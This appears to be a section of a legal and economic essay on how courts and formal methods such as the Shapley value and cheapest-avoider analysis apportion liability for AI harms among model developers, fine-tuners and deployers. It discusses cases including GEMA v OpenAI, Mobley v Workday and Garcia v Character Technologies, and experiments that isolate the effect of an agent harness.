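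Google's lawyers pointed out that the disputed text no longer appeared, since the company had revised the feature through machine learning. The court still granted the injunction. The argument may have been awkward for Google, because it tends to confirm that the company could change what the feature produced.

The ruling is only limited evidence about control. An order to stop does not require fault, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. Google also built the model, designed the feature and ran the service, so it was easy to say that nobody else had influence. If a small search company licensed a model through another firm's API, both firms would have influence, and the judgment contains no method for comparing how much each had. The small company would probably still be liable for the summary as its own statement, but the outcome of a claim against the model's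 developer would be much harder to predict.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with another German decision and finds that the two courts took different approaches to a common principle. Under that principle, a company largely loses the legal protection given to neutral intermediaries if its AI output appears to be its own statement. A lawsuit in Ontario may test a similar claim under Canadian law. Schneier reports that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

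*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes related American cases about social media. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated the output of TikTok's recommendation algorithm as the company's own expression, even though users had made the videos. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge ruled that a federal statute protects decisions to publish other people's content but not design choices such as beauty filters and weak age checks. A jury then awarded compensatory and punitive damages against Meta and Google. Federal appeals courts still disagree about how far the statute's protection goes.

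### The provider or the user

Google's users had typed only a name and one other word. A chatbot's user can contribute far more, and the company may then argue that the user was in control. LG München I dealt with this argument in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, published as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT had reproduced recognisable parts of nine song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the court ordered the companies to stop infringing and to disclose their income from the infringements, and declared them liable for damages. This was a full judgment at first instance, but Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reported in August that an appeal was under way.

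The court asked who had *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act, when ChatGPT's answers copied lyrics. The concept comes from criminal law, where it helps distinguish the person who commits an offence from someone who merely assists. The court found that OpenAI had this control because it had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models and was responsible for their architecture. OpenAI was also responsible for memorisation, in which a model comes to hold parts of its training data in its weights. GEMA's lawyers had only asked questions such as what the lyrics of a named song were, which triggered the copying but did not determine its content.

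OpenAI compared its service to an online recorder, where the user who selects a broadcast is legally the maker of the copy. The court rejected the comparison because a recorder does not influence what it records, while OpenAI had shaped the content of its models. It also rejected a comparison with online marketplaces, whose operators do not write the sellers' offers. The court accepted that a user who provokes an output could take over control of the act, but it did not say how much the user would have to do. A prompt that contained half a song and asked for the rest would be a harder case.

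The lyrics could have come from the model's weights or from the web. To rule out the web, GEMA's lawyers ran some of their tests with online search switched off, using custom agents, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer can configure. The court was willing to infer memorisation by comparing the original text with the answer to a simple prompt, and did not require anyone to locate the lyrics within the weights.

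The custom agents also had standing instructions, which described the chatbot as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. These instructions resemble a system prompt, and they push the model towards the conduct GEMA complained about. The court relied on the simple questions to explain why OpenAI was liable, and did not discuss the instructions. It would be risky to conclude that system prompts never shift control, because GEMA had used the ordinary chatbot as well as the agents, and an instruction to recite lyrics is mild compared with one that orders a model to ignore its safeguards.

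The same court heard a stronger version of the user-control argument in *GEMA v. Suno*, which it decided on 31 July 2026. GEMA's staff and lawyers had prompted Suno's song generator with the complete lyrics of well-known songs, their titles and a general style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". Suno argued that the outputs therefore came mainly from GEMA's prompts, according to the law firm CMS. Munich Regional Court I (2026) disagreed, because the claim concerned the music and the prompts specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno was responsible for the training data, the architecture and the training, and its models determined what the songs sounded like.

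GEMA had submitted some of the prompts many times: 176 times for one song, 124 for another and between 4 and 14 for each of the remaining four. The court did not regard this as steering, because GEMA used the same words in each attempt. A user who changes the prompt after every failure might be in a different position. The repetitions showed only that a given prompt does not always lead to an identical infringement. That reasoning is sound for deciding who shaped the output, but it leaves out how often infringement happens, which matters for measuring risk. A model that copies a song once in 176 attempts is less dangerous than one that copies it every time. GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing songs and that it had picked the clearest examples.

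The passage on prompts is in the part of the judgment that applies American copyright law, so American courts may well take a different view. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that the court held the provider liable instead of the user, and stresses that the judgment is not final. Suno, like OpenAI, was both developer and deployer, so the court did not have to separate the two roles in either case.

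The Court of Justice of the European Union may provide a more authoritative answer in *Like Company v. Google Ireland*. According to the court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), a Hungarian court referred the case after a chatbot displayed text partly identical to a press publisher's website. One issue is whether a chatbot's provider reproduces a text that appears in response to a user's prompt. The Advocate General, who advises the court, wrote that a chatbot's real-time reuse of press publications may infringe the publishers' rights, in an opinion that Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* dates to 3 November 2026. The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

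### A platform for users' fine-tuned models

A court in Hangzhou, China, heard a case in which users had done the fine-tuning. The defendant ran a platform where users could upload pictures and train image models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Some users trained models of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and shared them with others, who used them to make new pictures. The company with the Chinese rights to Ultraman sued the platform.

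The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had not infringed copyright directly, since users had supplied the pictures and trained the models. But it held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement, because the platform should have known about it and did not take the necessary measures. The court ordered the platform to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in December 2024, which made it final.

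Several facts counted against the platform. It supplied the base models and computing power, earned money from its users and displayed the Ultraman models prominently. The character was famous enough for the platform to recognise easily, and it could have blocked such models without much difficulty. These facts mostly concern the platform's abilities to see and to stop infringement, which the Product Liability Directive's definition of manufacturer's control largely leaves out. They matter under Chinese law because an online service can share liability for its users' infringement if it knows, or should know, about it and fails to act.

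The Hangzhou court, like the judges in Munich, gave great weight to who had chosen the training examples. OpenAI and Suno had chosen theirs and so infringed directly, while the platform was only indirectly liable because it had left the choice to its users. By contrast, such a platform might itself count as the modifier under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act if it controls the weights.

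The Hangzhou ruling does not settle what legal duties a fine-tuner has, because the users who trained the models were not defendants. It also concerned a product with an obvious purpose. A platform can see that a model called "Ultraman" will produce pictures of Ultraman, but it would have to run tests to discover that a model for business correspondence had become more likely to give unsafe answers about drug doses.

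### A vendor as its customers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, unlike in *Moffatt*, the claimant is suing the company that sold the software instead of the companies that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination in federal court in California.

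Workday was not the employer for these jobs, so Mobley needed another way to bring it within the discrimination statutes. Those statutes define an employer to include its agents. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, with the consent of both and subject to the principal's control. American courts use the right-to-control test mainly to decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. The hiring party is liable for an employee's wrongs but usually not for a contractor's. Courts ask whether the hiring party has the right to direct how the worker does the job, even if it never uses that right. Relevant facts include who supplies the tools, who sets the hours, how long the relationship lasts and whether the worker has a separate business.

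This test, applied strictly, would not suit Mobley's claim well, because Workday sells similar software to many employers and a single customer probably cannot tell it how to design its models. In July 2024, however, Judge Rita Lin focused on delegation. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. According to the complaint, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, since it recommended some applicants and rejected others. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after Mobley had applied, which suggested that no person had made the decision. Judge Lin contrasted such tools with a spreadsheet or an email program, whose maker takes no part in the employer's choice.

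The two tests can therefore support different conclusions. The more discretion a vendor's software has, the less control the customer has over each decision, which makes the vendor look less like an agent under the right-to-control test. But the same discretion is evidence that the customer has delegated a real decision. Under the delegation test, a court would ask who set the criteria. A hospital that configures the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence has made that choice itself. But if Workday's model ranks the licensed nurses and the hospital sees only the top ten, Workday has taken part in the selection.

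The 2024 order ruled on a motion to dismiss, so it did not find Workday liable. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The judge dismissed other parts of Mobley's case, including the theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action on a preliminary basis, again without finding that discrimination had occurred. Workday was the alleged agent, and the 2024 order only let the claim continue, so Hilbert is mistaken in writing that the company was "held liable as a principal".

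Hilbert also discusses applying agency law differently, by treating the AI itself as the deployer's agent, and Schneier thinks the law should do this. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, takes the more conventional view that a computer program is an instrument of its user. Either approach makes it fairly easy to hold the deployer responsible. Hilbert recognises that it is unclear whether agency law also covers the company whose training decisions shaped the system. The fine-tuner in the pharmacy example would be hard to describe as the pharmacy's agent, because it trained the model before the pharmacy adopted it and did not act on the pharmacy's instructions.

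### A supplier of a component

Plaintiffs can also use product liability law against a company further up the supply chain. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* arose from the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models.

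American law is cautious about liability for component suppliers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, also by the American Law Institute, the supplier of a component is liable in two situations:

1. The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

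The rule protects, for example, a company that sells non-defective switches to a manufacturer that installs them in a badly designed saw. The switch maker usually does not know enough about the saw to judge its safety, and it would be wasteful to make every supplier inspect its customers' designs. Helping to redesign the saw around the switch might count as substantial participation, but technical advice about a component is not enough by itself.

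Garcia's complaint alleged that the model behind Character.AI originated at Google, and that Google contributed money, staff and technology and substantially participated in integrating its models into the service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that these allegations were enough for the claim against Google as a component manufacturer to proceed. She also allowed a claim that Google aided and abetted the alleged wrongdoing, based partly on allegations that it supplied cloud computing while knowing of the dangers. Google denied having designed or managed the app or any of its components.

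Like the order in *Mobley*, this was a decision on a motion to dismiss. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component or how much it had participated. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions within it. That is more limited than treating a whole chatbot as a product, which Hilbert notes one decision did. She was also "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, which left an important defence open.

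Under the component rule, the patient in the pharmacy example could use the first route against the developer if a court regarded the base model's weak caution about doses as a defect, even though the developer had never heard of the pharmacy. The developer might answer that a general-purpose model is not defective merely because it needs a pharmacist's review when it orders medicines. If the court agreed, the patient would need the second route, which would probably fail against a developer that had only published its weights. It would be more likely to succeed if the developer's engineers had helped the pharmacy connect the model to its ordering system. Meeting notes, shared code and support tickets could then be better evidence than anything in the model itself.

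### Which facts recur

Four kinds of fact appear repeatedly in these cases, although the courts gave them different legal effects.

- Selecting the training data made OpenAI and Suno directly responsible for copying. The Hangzhou platform avoided direct liability because its users had made the selection.
- Branding and presentation mattered for Air Canada and Google, whose chatbot and summaries appeared on their own websites. A claimant can prove this with a screenshot, but it identifies the company facing the customer, which may not be the company that introduced the error.
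- The design of the feature counted against Google, whose summaries drew their own conclusions, and Garcia's claims against Character Technologies also depended on it. In *Mobley*, the issue was whether the software made recommendations or only applied the employer's rules.
- The power to check or change the system was part of the case against Google, and the power to block infringing models was part of the case against the Hangzhou platform. In both, the court considered what the company could have done and did not need a detailed record of who had done what.

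Courts have hardly tested the evidence that would distinguish a developer from a fine-tuner or a deployer. None of these rulings decided the liability of a company that had fine-tuned another company's model. System prompts came up only indirectly, through GEMA's custom agents. Tool grants were not in dispute, although Workday's alleged power to reject applicants without human review raises a similar problem.

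Internal logs played almost no role. The Munich claimants relied mainly on their own prompts and the resulting outputs, and Mobley inferred automation from the time of an email. This outside evidence was enough because each claimant only had to connect a harm to one company, not divide it among several. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did have to divide blame between a carmaker and a driver, but none of the six rulings this section compares, nor the judgment against Suno, assigns percentages of blame to a developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer.

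## Formal methods for computing each party's share

Courts do not always follow clear or consistent principles when dividing a loss, as Ferey and Dehez (2016) observe in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*. Researchers in other fields have developed more exact methods. Computer scientists have defined a degree of responsibility, game theorists use the Shapley value, and many economists would put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

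These methods need numbers, and every number given here for the pharmacy example is invented. Experiments that change one layer of a real system at a time could supply real ones. Suppose that each company made one careless choice and had one careful alternative. The developer could have trained its model to question dangerous doses, the fine-tuner could have preserved the model's remaining caution, and the pharmacy could have kept its pharmacist's review. The number of harmful orders depends on which careless choices are present:

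| Careless choices present | Harmful orders per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Developer | 1 |
| Fine-tuner | 2 |
| Pharmacy | 1 |
| Developer and fine-tuner | 5 |
| Developer and pharmacy | 4 |
| Fine-tuner and pharmacy | 11 |
| All three | 20 |

The but-for test removes one careless choice and leaves the others in place. Without the developer's careless choice, harmful orders fall from 20 to 11, so care by the developer would have prevented 9. The same calculation gives 16 for the fine-tuner and 15 for the pharmacy. The three figures add up to 40, twice the 20 harmful orders that occurred, so they cannot be shares of the harm.

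A breakdown of the 20 orders consistent with the table shows the double counting more clearly. Four orders required carelessness by only one company (the developer in one, the fine-tuner in two and the pharmacy in one). Twelve required carelessness by two companies, which were the fine-tuner and the pharmacy in eight cases. The last four required carelessness by all three. The but-for test counts each of the twelve twice and each of the last four three times.

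Real causes can overlap in the same way. *Causality and Association* (2007) cites population studies in which asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 6, smoking by about 11, and the two together by about 51. The excess risk for a smoker exposed to asbestos is therefore 50 times the ordinary risk. Removing the asbestos would eliminate 40 of those 50, and removing the smoking would eliminate 45.

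### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* starts with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was decisive, yet it seems wrong to conclude that nobody's vote helped cause the victory.

Their method uses a causal model, which consists of variables for the relevant facts and equations for how each fact depends on the others. An analyst can change one variable and work out what would have followed. Roughly speaking, an act is a cause if the outcome depends on it, either as things stood or after the analyst changes some of the other facts. If *k* is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the act becomes decisive, then

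degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1.

In each of the four pharmacy orders that needed all three careless choices, any one company could have prevented the order, so each has a degree of 1, and the degrees add up to 3. If either the developer's or the fine-tuner's carelessness alone had been enough for an order, whatever the pharmacy did, those two companies would each have a degree of 1/2 and the pharmacy would have 0. The table would still fit if one of the 20 orders were of this kind, so an investigator would have to examine individual orders to assign the degrees.

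The measure therefore indicates how close a party was to being decisive and does not divide a loss into percentages. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also suggest adding weights, and give the example of a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They put each person's degree at 1/2 before weighting, but this seems to be a slip. Removing either load would have kept the porch standing, so both degrees are 1 by their definition, and their weighted formula leaves them at 1.

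The choice of variables can also change each party's degree. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model records only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree rises to 1 and Billy's falls to 0. A log of the order of events could make a similar difference for an AI system, provided the analyst includes that order in the model.

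The method has some experimental support as a description of how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports a study of a group counting game in which the method predicted participants' judgments better than a simple counterfactual model. It fits tort law less well. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge the legal principle that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

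### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953) showed that three axioms fix a unique value for each player in a cooperative game. His *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) gives the simplest way to calculate it. The players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the average of what it adds to the players already there. In a liability case, the players are the careless parties and the value to be divided is the harm.

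Three companies can join in six sequences. In the first row of the next table, the developer joins first and adds 1 harmful order, the fine-tuner raises the total from 1 to 5, and the pharmacy raises it from 5 to 20.

| Order of joining | Developer adds | Fine-tuner adds | Pharmacy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, fine-tuner, pharmacy | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Developer, pharmacy, fine-tuner | 1 | 16 | 3 |
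| Fine-tuner, developer, pharmacy | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Fine-tuner, pharmacy, developer | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Pharmacy, developer, fine-tuner | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Pharmacy, fine-tuner, developer | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Average | 4.33 | 8.33 | 7.33 |

The averages add up to 20, of which the developer's share is about 22%, the fine-tuner's 42% and the pharmacy's 37% (the percentages total 101 because of rounding). The joining sequences are used only for averaging, so it does not matter that the developer acted first. Taking the earlier breakdown of the 20 orders and dividing each harmful order equally among the companies whose carelessness was necessary for it gives the same result.

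Halving the but-for figures would give 22.5, 40 and 37.5 per cent, which is very close. This shortcut fails when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, because both but-for figures are then zero. The Shapley value divides the loss equally between the people who started the fires. Ferey and Dehez apply it to a range of such cases in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*.

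Ferey and Dehez defend the Shapley value in their 2016 article by citing three properties that make sense in law: the shares add up to the whole loss, parties with identical effects pay the same, and a party's payment cannot rise if its added effects fall. They also propose limiting court orders so that each party or group pays at least the harm it would have caused alone and at most the extra harm its participation caused.

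For the fine-tuner, these limits are 2 and 16 of the 20 harmful orders, so a court could charge it between 10 and 80 per cent of the loss and stay within them. The figure of 42 per cent also depends on assuming that the companies differ only in the harm they caused.

### The cheapest avoider

The economic approach to accidents starts from prevention. According to *The Costs of Accidents*, a reassessment of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work, people used to think the only relevant economic question about accidents was how best to compensate victims. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase changed that in the 1960s. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) states the goal as minimising the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents.

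In Shavell's example, one injurer might cause an accident that would cost 100. Without care, the accident has a 15% probability. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the probability to 10%, while high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best even though high care would prevent more accidents. An injurer who must pay for every accident bears this whole total, and so will also choose moderate care.

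When several parties are involved, a common rule is to hold the cheapest avoider liable, meaning the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) emphasize which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them. The two tests may point to different companies. For example, a developer may understand its model's weaknesses better than anyone else, while the pharmacy has the cheaper remedy.

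Suppose each harmful order costs 100 euros and, for every 10,000 conversations, taking care costs the developer 900 euros, the fine-tuner 300 and the pharmacy 150.

| Who takes care | Cost of care (euros) | Remaining harm (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Developer | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Fine-tuner | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Pharmacy | 150 | 500 | 650 |
| Developer and fine-tuner | 1,200 | 100 | 1,300 |
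| Developer and pharmacy | 1,050 | 200 | 1,250 |
| Fine-tuner and pharmacy | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| All three | 1,350 | 0 | 1,350 |

The pharmacy's review is the best single precaution, but the cheapest outcome requires care from both the pharmacy and the fine-tuner. If a court makes the pharmacy pay for everything, the pharmacy will restore its review, but the fine-tuner will have no reason to change. The total cost will then be 650 euros instead of 550, unless the pharmacy pays the fine-tuner to take care. This would be worthwhile for the pharmacy because the fine-tuner's care costs 300 euros and would reduce the pharmacy's liability by 400 euros.

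In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) limit the rule to accidents that either party can prevent alone, so once one takes care, the other should spend nothing. The rule therefore doesn't cover the pharmacy example, where the review misses some orders that better fine-tuning would have stopped. They also find that the rule can fail even where it applies, because companies often don't know each other's costs and cannot predict whom a court will hold liable. Each company's care also reduces the other's expected liability, so both are tempted to spend too little. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that fines for careless conduct, imposed whether or not an accident follows, would work better, although they assume an ideal regulator.

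The economic answer differs from the Shapley shares because the Shapley calculation leaves out the cost of care. The Shapley shares assign the developer 22 per cent of the harm, but at these prices the developer should do nothing, because once the other two take care, its 900 euros would prevent only 100 euros of harm. If its precaution cost 50 euros instead, the cheapest outcome would be 400 euros in all, with the developer and the pharmacy taking care and the fine-tuner doing nothing. The Shapley shares of the original 20 orders would not change.

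Deciding who should take care also does not settle who pays for the one harmful order that remains after the fine-tuner and the pharmacy have both taken care. *Sharing Residual Liability* notes that legal systems have traditionally put such a loss entirely on the injurer or entirely on the victim, and considers the case for dividing it.

### Shares as incentives

Ferey and Dehez concede that a fair division may not minimise total costs, and the pharmacy example shows how. Suppose that each careless company must pay its Shapley share and that the pharmacy already takes care. The developer and the fine-tuner then cause five harmful orders between them, and the fine-tuner's share is three orders, or 300 euros. Its precaution also costs 300 euros, so it gains nothing by taking care, even though doing so would prevent 400 euros of harm.

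Under the but-for figures, the fine-tuner would owe the full 400 euros, which would give it the right incentive. But when all three companies are careless, they would pay a total of 4,000 euros for 2,000 euros of harm. Ferey and Dehez report that, more generally, minimising social costs can require several injurers to pay more in total than the victim lost. The victim would then receive too much, or the surplus would have to go elsewhere.

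*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* reaches the more favourable result that Shapley shares give injurers optimal incentives, essentially because the victim is fully compensated. Both results may be right under different rules about who has to pay. In the example, the fine-tuner's incentive is too weak because the developer, whose precaution is not worth its cost, pays for two of the five harmful orders. If only companies that neglected a worthwhile precaution had to pay, the fine-tuner would owe all 500 euros and so would take care.

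When nobody knows what caused a particular harm, a related economic proposal makes each party liable in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that it would not have happened without the spraying. A cold costs $300, so Joe's share is $100. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, finds that this kind of proportional liability leads to socially ideal behaviour. The pharmacy case is harder because more than one company could have prevented some of the harmful orders. For a harmful order picked at random from the 20, the chance that one company's care would have prevented it is 45% for the developer, 80% for the fine-tuner and 75% for the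 pharmacy.

### Choosing the careful alternative

Every figure in the first table compares what a company did with an alternative that somebody has to choose. The pharmacy might argue that a reasonable business would have reviewed only half of its orders, picked at random. Its care would then prevent half as many harmful orders, and its Shapley share would fall from 7.33 to 3.67, while the fine-tuner's would rise to 10.67 and the developer's to 5.17. The shares would total 19.5 because half a harmful order would remain on average even if everyone took care. The pharmacy's percentage would drop from 37 to 19, although nobody's conduct has changed.

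Researchers who study groups of AI agents also have to choose a baseline. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining collective behaviour, uses Shapley values to measure each agent's contribution. To value a group of agents, it lets them act as they have learned to while all the others follow a "baseline policy". A passive baseline and a competent one could produce very different shares. In a lawsuit, the natural baseline is the standard of reasonable care, but a court has to decide what reasonable care required of each company before it can calculate their shares.

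### Dividing one company into two

Shares also depend on how many parties the analyst counts. Suppose two firms do the fine-tuning. One picks the training examples and the other runs the training, and the fine-tuning does harm only if neither checks the examples. The Shapley value then assigns 5.33 harmful orders to each firm, or 10.67 together, compared with 8.33 for a single fine-tuner. The shares of the developer and the pharmacy fall, even though neither has done anything differently.

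The effect reverses if the firms train the model one after the other and either round alone would have removed its caution. Their combined share is then only 6 harmful orders, while the pharmacy's rises from 7.33 to 9. A company could therefore gain or lose by moving part of its work into a subsidiary. Shapley found that splitting players makes little difference in an economic model where every player is already small compared with the whole, but an AI supply chain with three or four large companies does not meet that condition.

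Weights can correct the first distortion. If each of the two firms has half the weight of the developer or the pharmacy, their combined share returns to 8.33. But the court then has to decide which firms belong together, and a contract or a shared owner may not be enough to decide that.

The work also grows quickly with the number of parties. Each combination of careless choices needs a test or an estimate, and there are eight combinations for three companies, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) avoids this work for one kind of problem, in which losses spread along paths from one party to the next. It gives more weight to parties that appear on many paths, especially short ones. These weights equal a Shapley value, and a shortcut makes them quick to compute even for large networks. The shortcut depends on how the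 paper models losses, so it may not help where a weakness in an AI model and a missing check combine to cause harm.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual agents when the same actions can lead to different outcomes. It contrasts this approach with an earlier use of Shapley shares that assumed fixed outcomes. A probabilistic approach suits language models better, since the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time. Applying it to a deployed product would require measuring the relevant probabilities.

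### Causal contribution and blame

A party can contribute a great deal to a harm without deserving much blame. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame separately, as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

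By the same reasoning, a developer would have a degree of blame of 0.05 if it saw only a 5% chance that its model's weak caution would be decisive in a harm. Judging blame by the developer's own estimate would reward it for not looking into the risk. Chockler and Halpern therefore note that a court may prefer to ask what a party should have known. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without learning that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero given what the doctor believed, but high given what the medical literature and a simple test would have shown. The definition works with either set of beliefs and doesn't determine which to use. Chockler and Halpern accept that it also leaves out most of what matters about intention.

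Ferey and Dehez use weights to bring fault into the Shapley value. They illustrate this with *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an English case in which an employee fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt and a hospital later negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the additional harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank alone had caused the fall, so it bore all of the first amount. The bank and the hospital trust had both contributed to the amputation, because she would not have been in the hospital's care without the fall, and the court assigned 25% of the second amount to the bank and 75% to the trust. The bank's total was therefore about £82,000. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the two would have split the second amount equally, and the bank would have owed about £110,000.

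The court's method corresponds exactly to a weighted Shapley value, but the weights came from the judges' view that the hospital was much more responsible for the amputation. In the pharmacy example, a court might think it especially bad to remove a working safeguard and give the pharmacy three times the weight of each of the other companies. The pharmacy's share would rise from 37 to about 55 per cent, the fine-tuner's would fall to 29 and the developer's to about 17. The court would need other evidence to justify a weight of three, such as proof that the pharmacy knew the review had been catching dangerous orders.

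## Experiments that change one layer and hold the rest fixed

To measure the fine-tuner's effect in the pharmacy example, a tester would run the ordering system thousands of times with the fine-tuned weights and thousands of times with the original weights, then compare the number of dangerous orders. The prompt, tools and checks would stay the same, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the change in weights.

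Business records rarely allow such a clean comparison. If dangerous orders rise in the month the pharmacy adopts the fine-tuned model, the cause may be the new weights or a new system prompt the pharmacy wrote that month. *CARE* (2026), which describes a way to improve customer-service agents already in use, warns against blaming a change just because it coincided with a failure. Where feasible, its method replays the failed case and varies the model, the instructions and the tools or harness independently. If the replays do not isolate a cause, the case keeps a label for multiple or unknown causes.

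Swapping one layer measures its effect only in combination with the particular versions of the other layers used in the experiment. Shapley shares depend on the results for every combination of layers, but most published experiments vary only one or two layers. Many of these experiments measure how often a system completes a task, which is at best indirect evidence of how often it causes harm.

### The harness

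In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) kept a small model (1.2 billion parameters) fixed and removed parts of the software around it. The whole system runs on an ordinary laptop. It had to find nine security flaws that the researchers had planted in a C program of about 550 lines, which also contained harmless code designed to look suspicious.

In the full pipeline, several copies of the model searched the code in different roles, helped by pattern-matching rules. A second stage then fed the program inputs, many of them based on handmade examples, while a standard tool checked for memory errors. This pipeline found all nine flaws. The researchers then removed the pattern-matching rules, the handmade examples and a step that tidied up the labels. The inputs that the model wrote by itself triggered none of the nine flaws. The model's answers cited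 the right line of code for two flaws and named the right type of flaw for only one.

A breakdown by component supports the same conclusion. Pattern-matched and handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine discoveries, and the only one credited to the model's analysis of the code duplicated a result from another part of the pipeline.

Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score is partly a product of tuning, since they tested one program and revised the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws. They rely instead on the gap between the two configurations, arguing that tuning cannot help the model once the handmade parts are gone. That is true, but tuning does help the full pipeline, which widens the gap. On an unfamiliar program the full pipeline might find four flaws out of nine, and the gap would shrink. The two scores also do not measure quite the same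 thing, because the stripped-down version earned credit only for flaws that the model itself had exposed or cited. An early version of the scoring code even produced a false 100% by reading the answers from comments in the program.

The researchers did not vary model size and do not claim that harnesses matter more than models. They cite AgentFlow, a separate project that automates harness design, for evidence from larger models. It reports that pass rates on 89 computer-terminal tasks ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses using the same model.

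*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) explains that such public comparisons are weak because different teams built the harnesses with different budgets, and the products differ in many ways at once. GPT-5 completed 46% of one set of programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another, but the public data do not show which component made the difference. A deployer and a harness vendor in a dispute may disagree about exactly that.

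More controlled studies also find large effects from the harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered predictions and tested three harness designs with five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The choice of design changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model tested gained the most from a structured harness, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, 48.1% and 61.7% in three harnesses.

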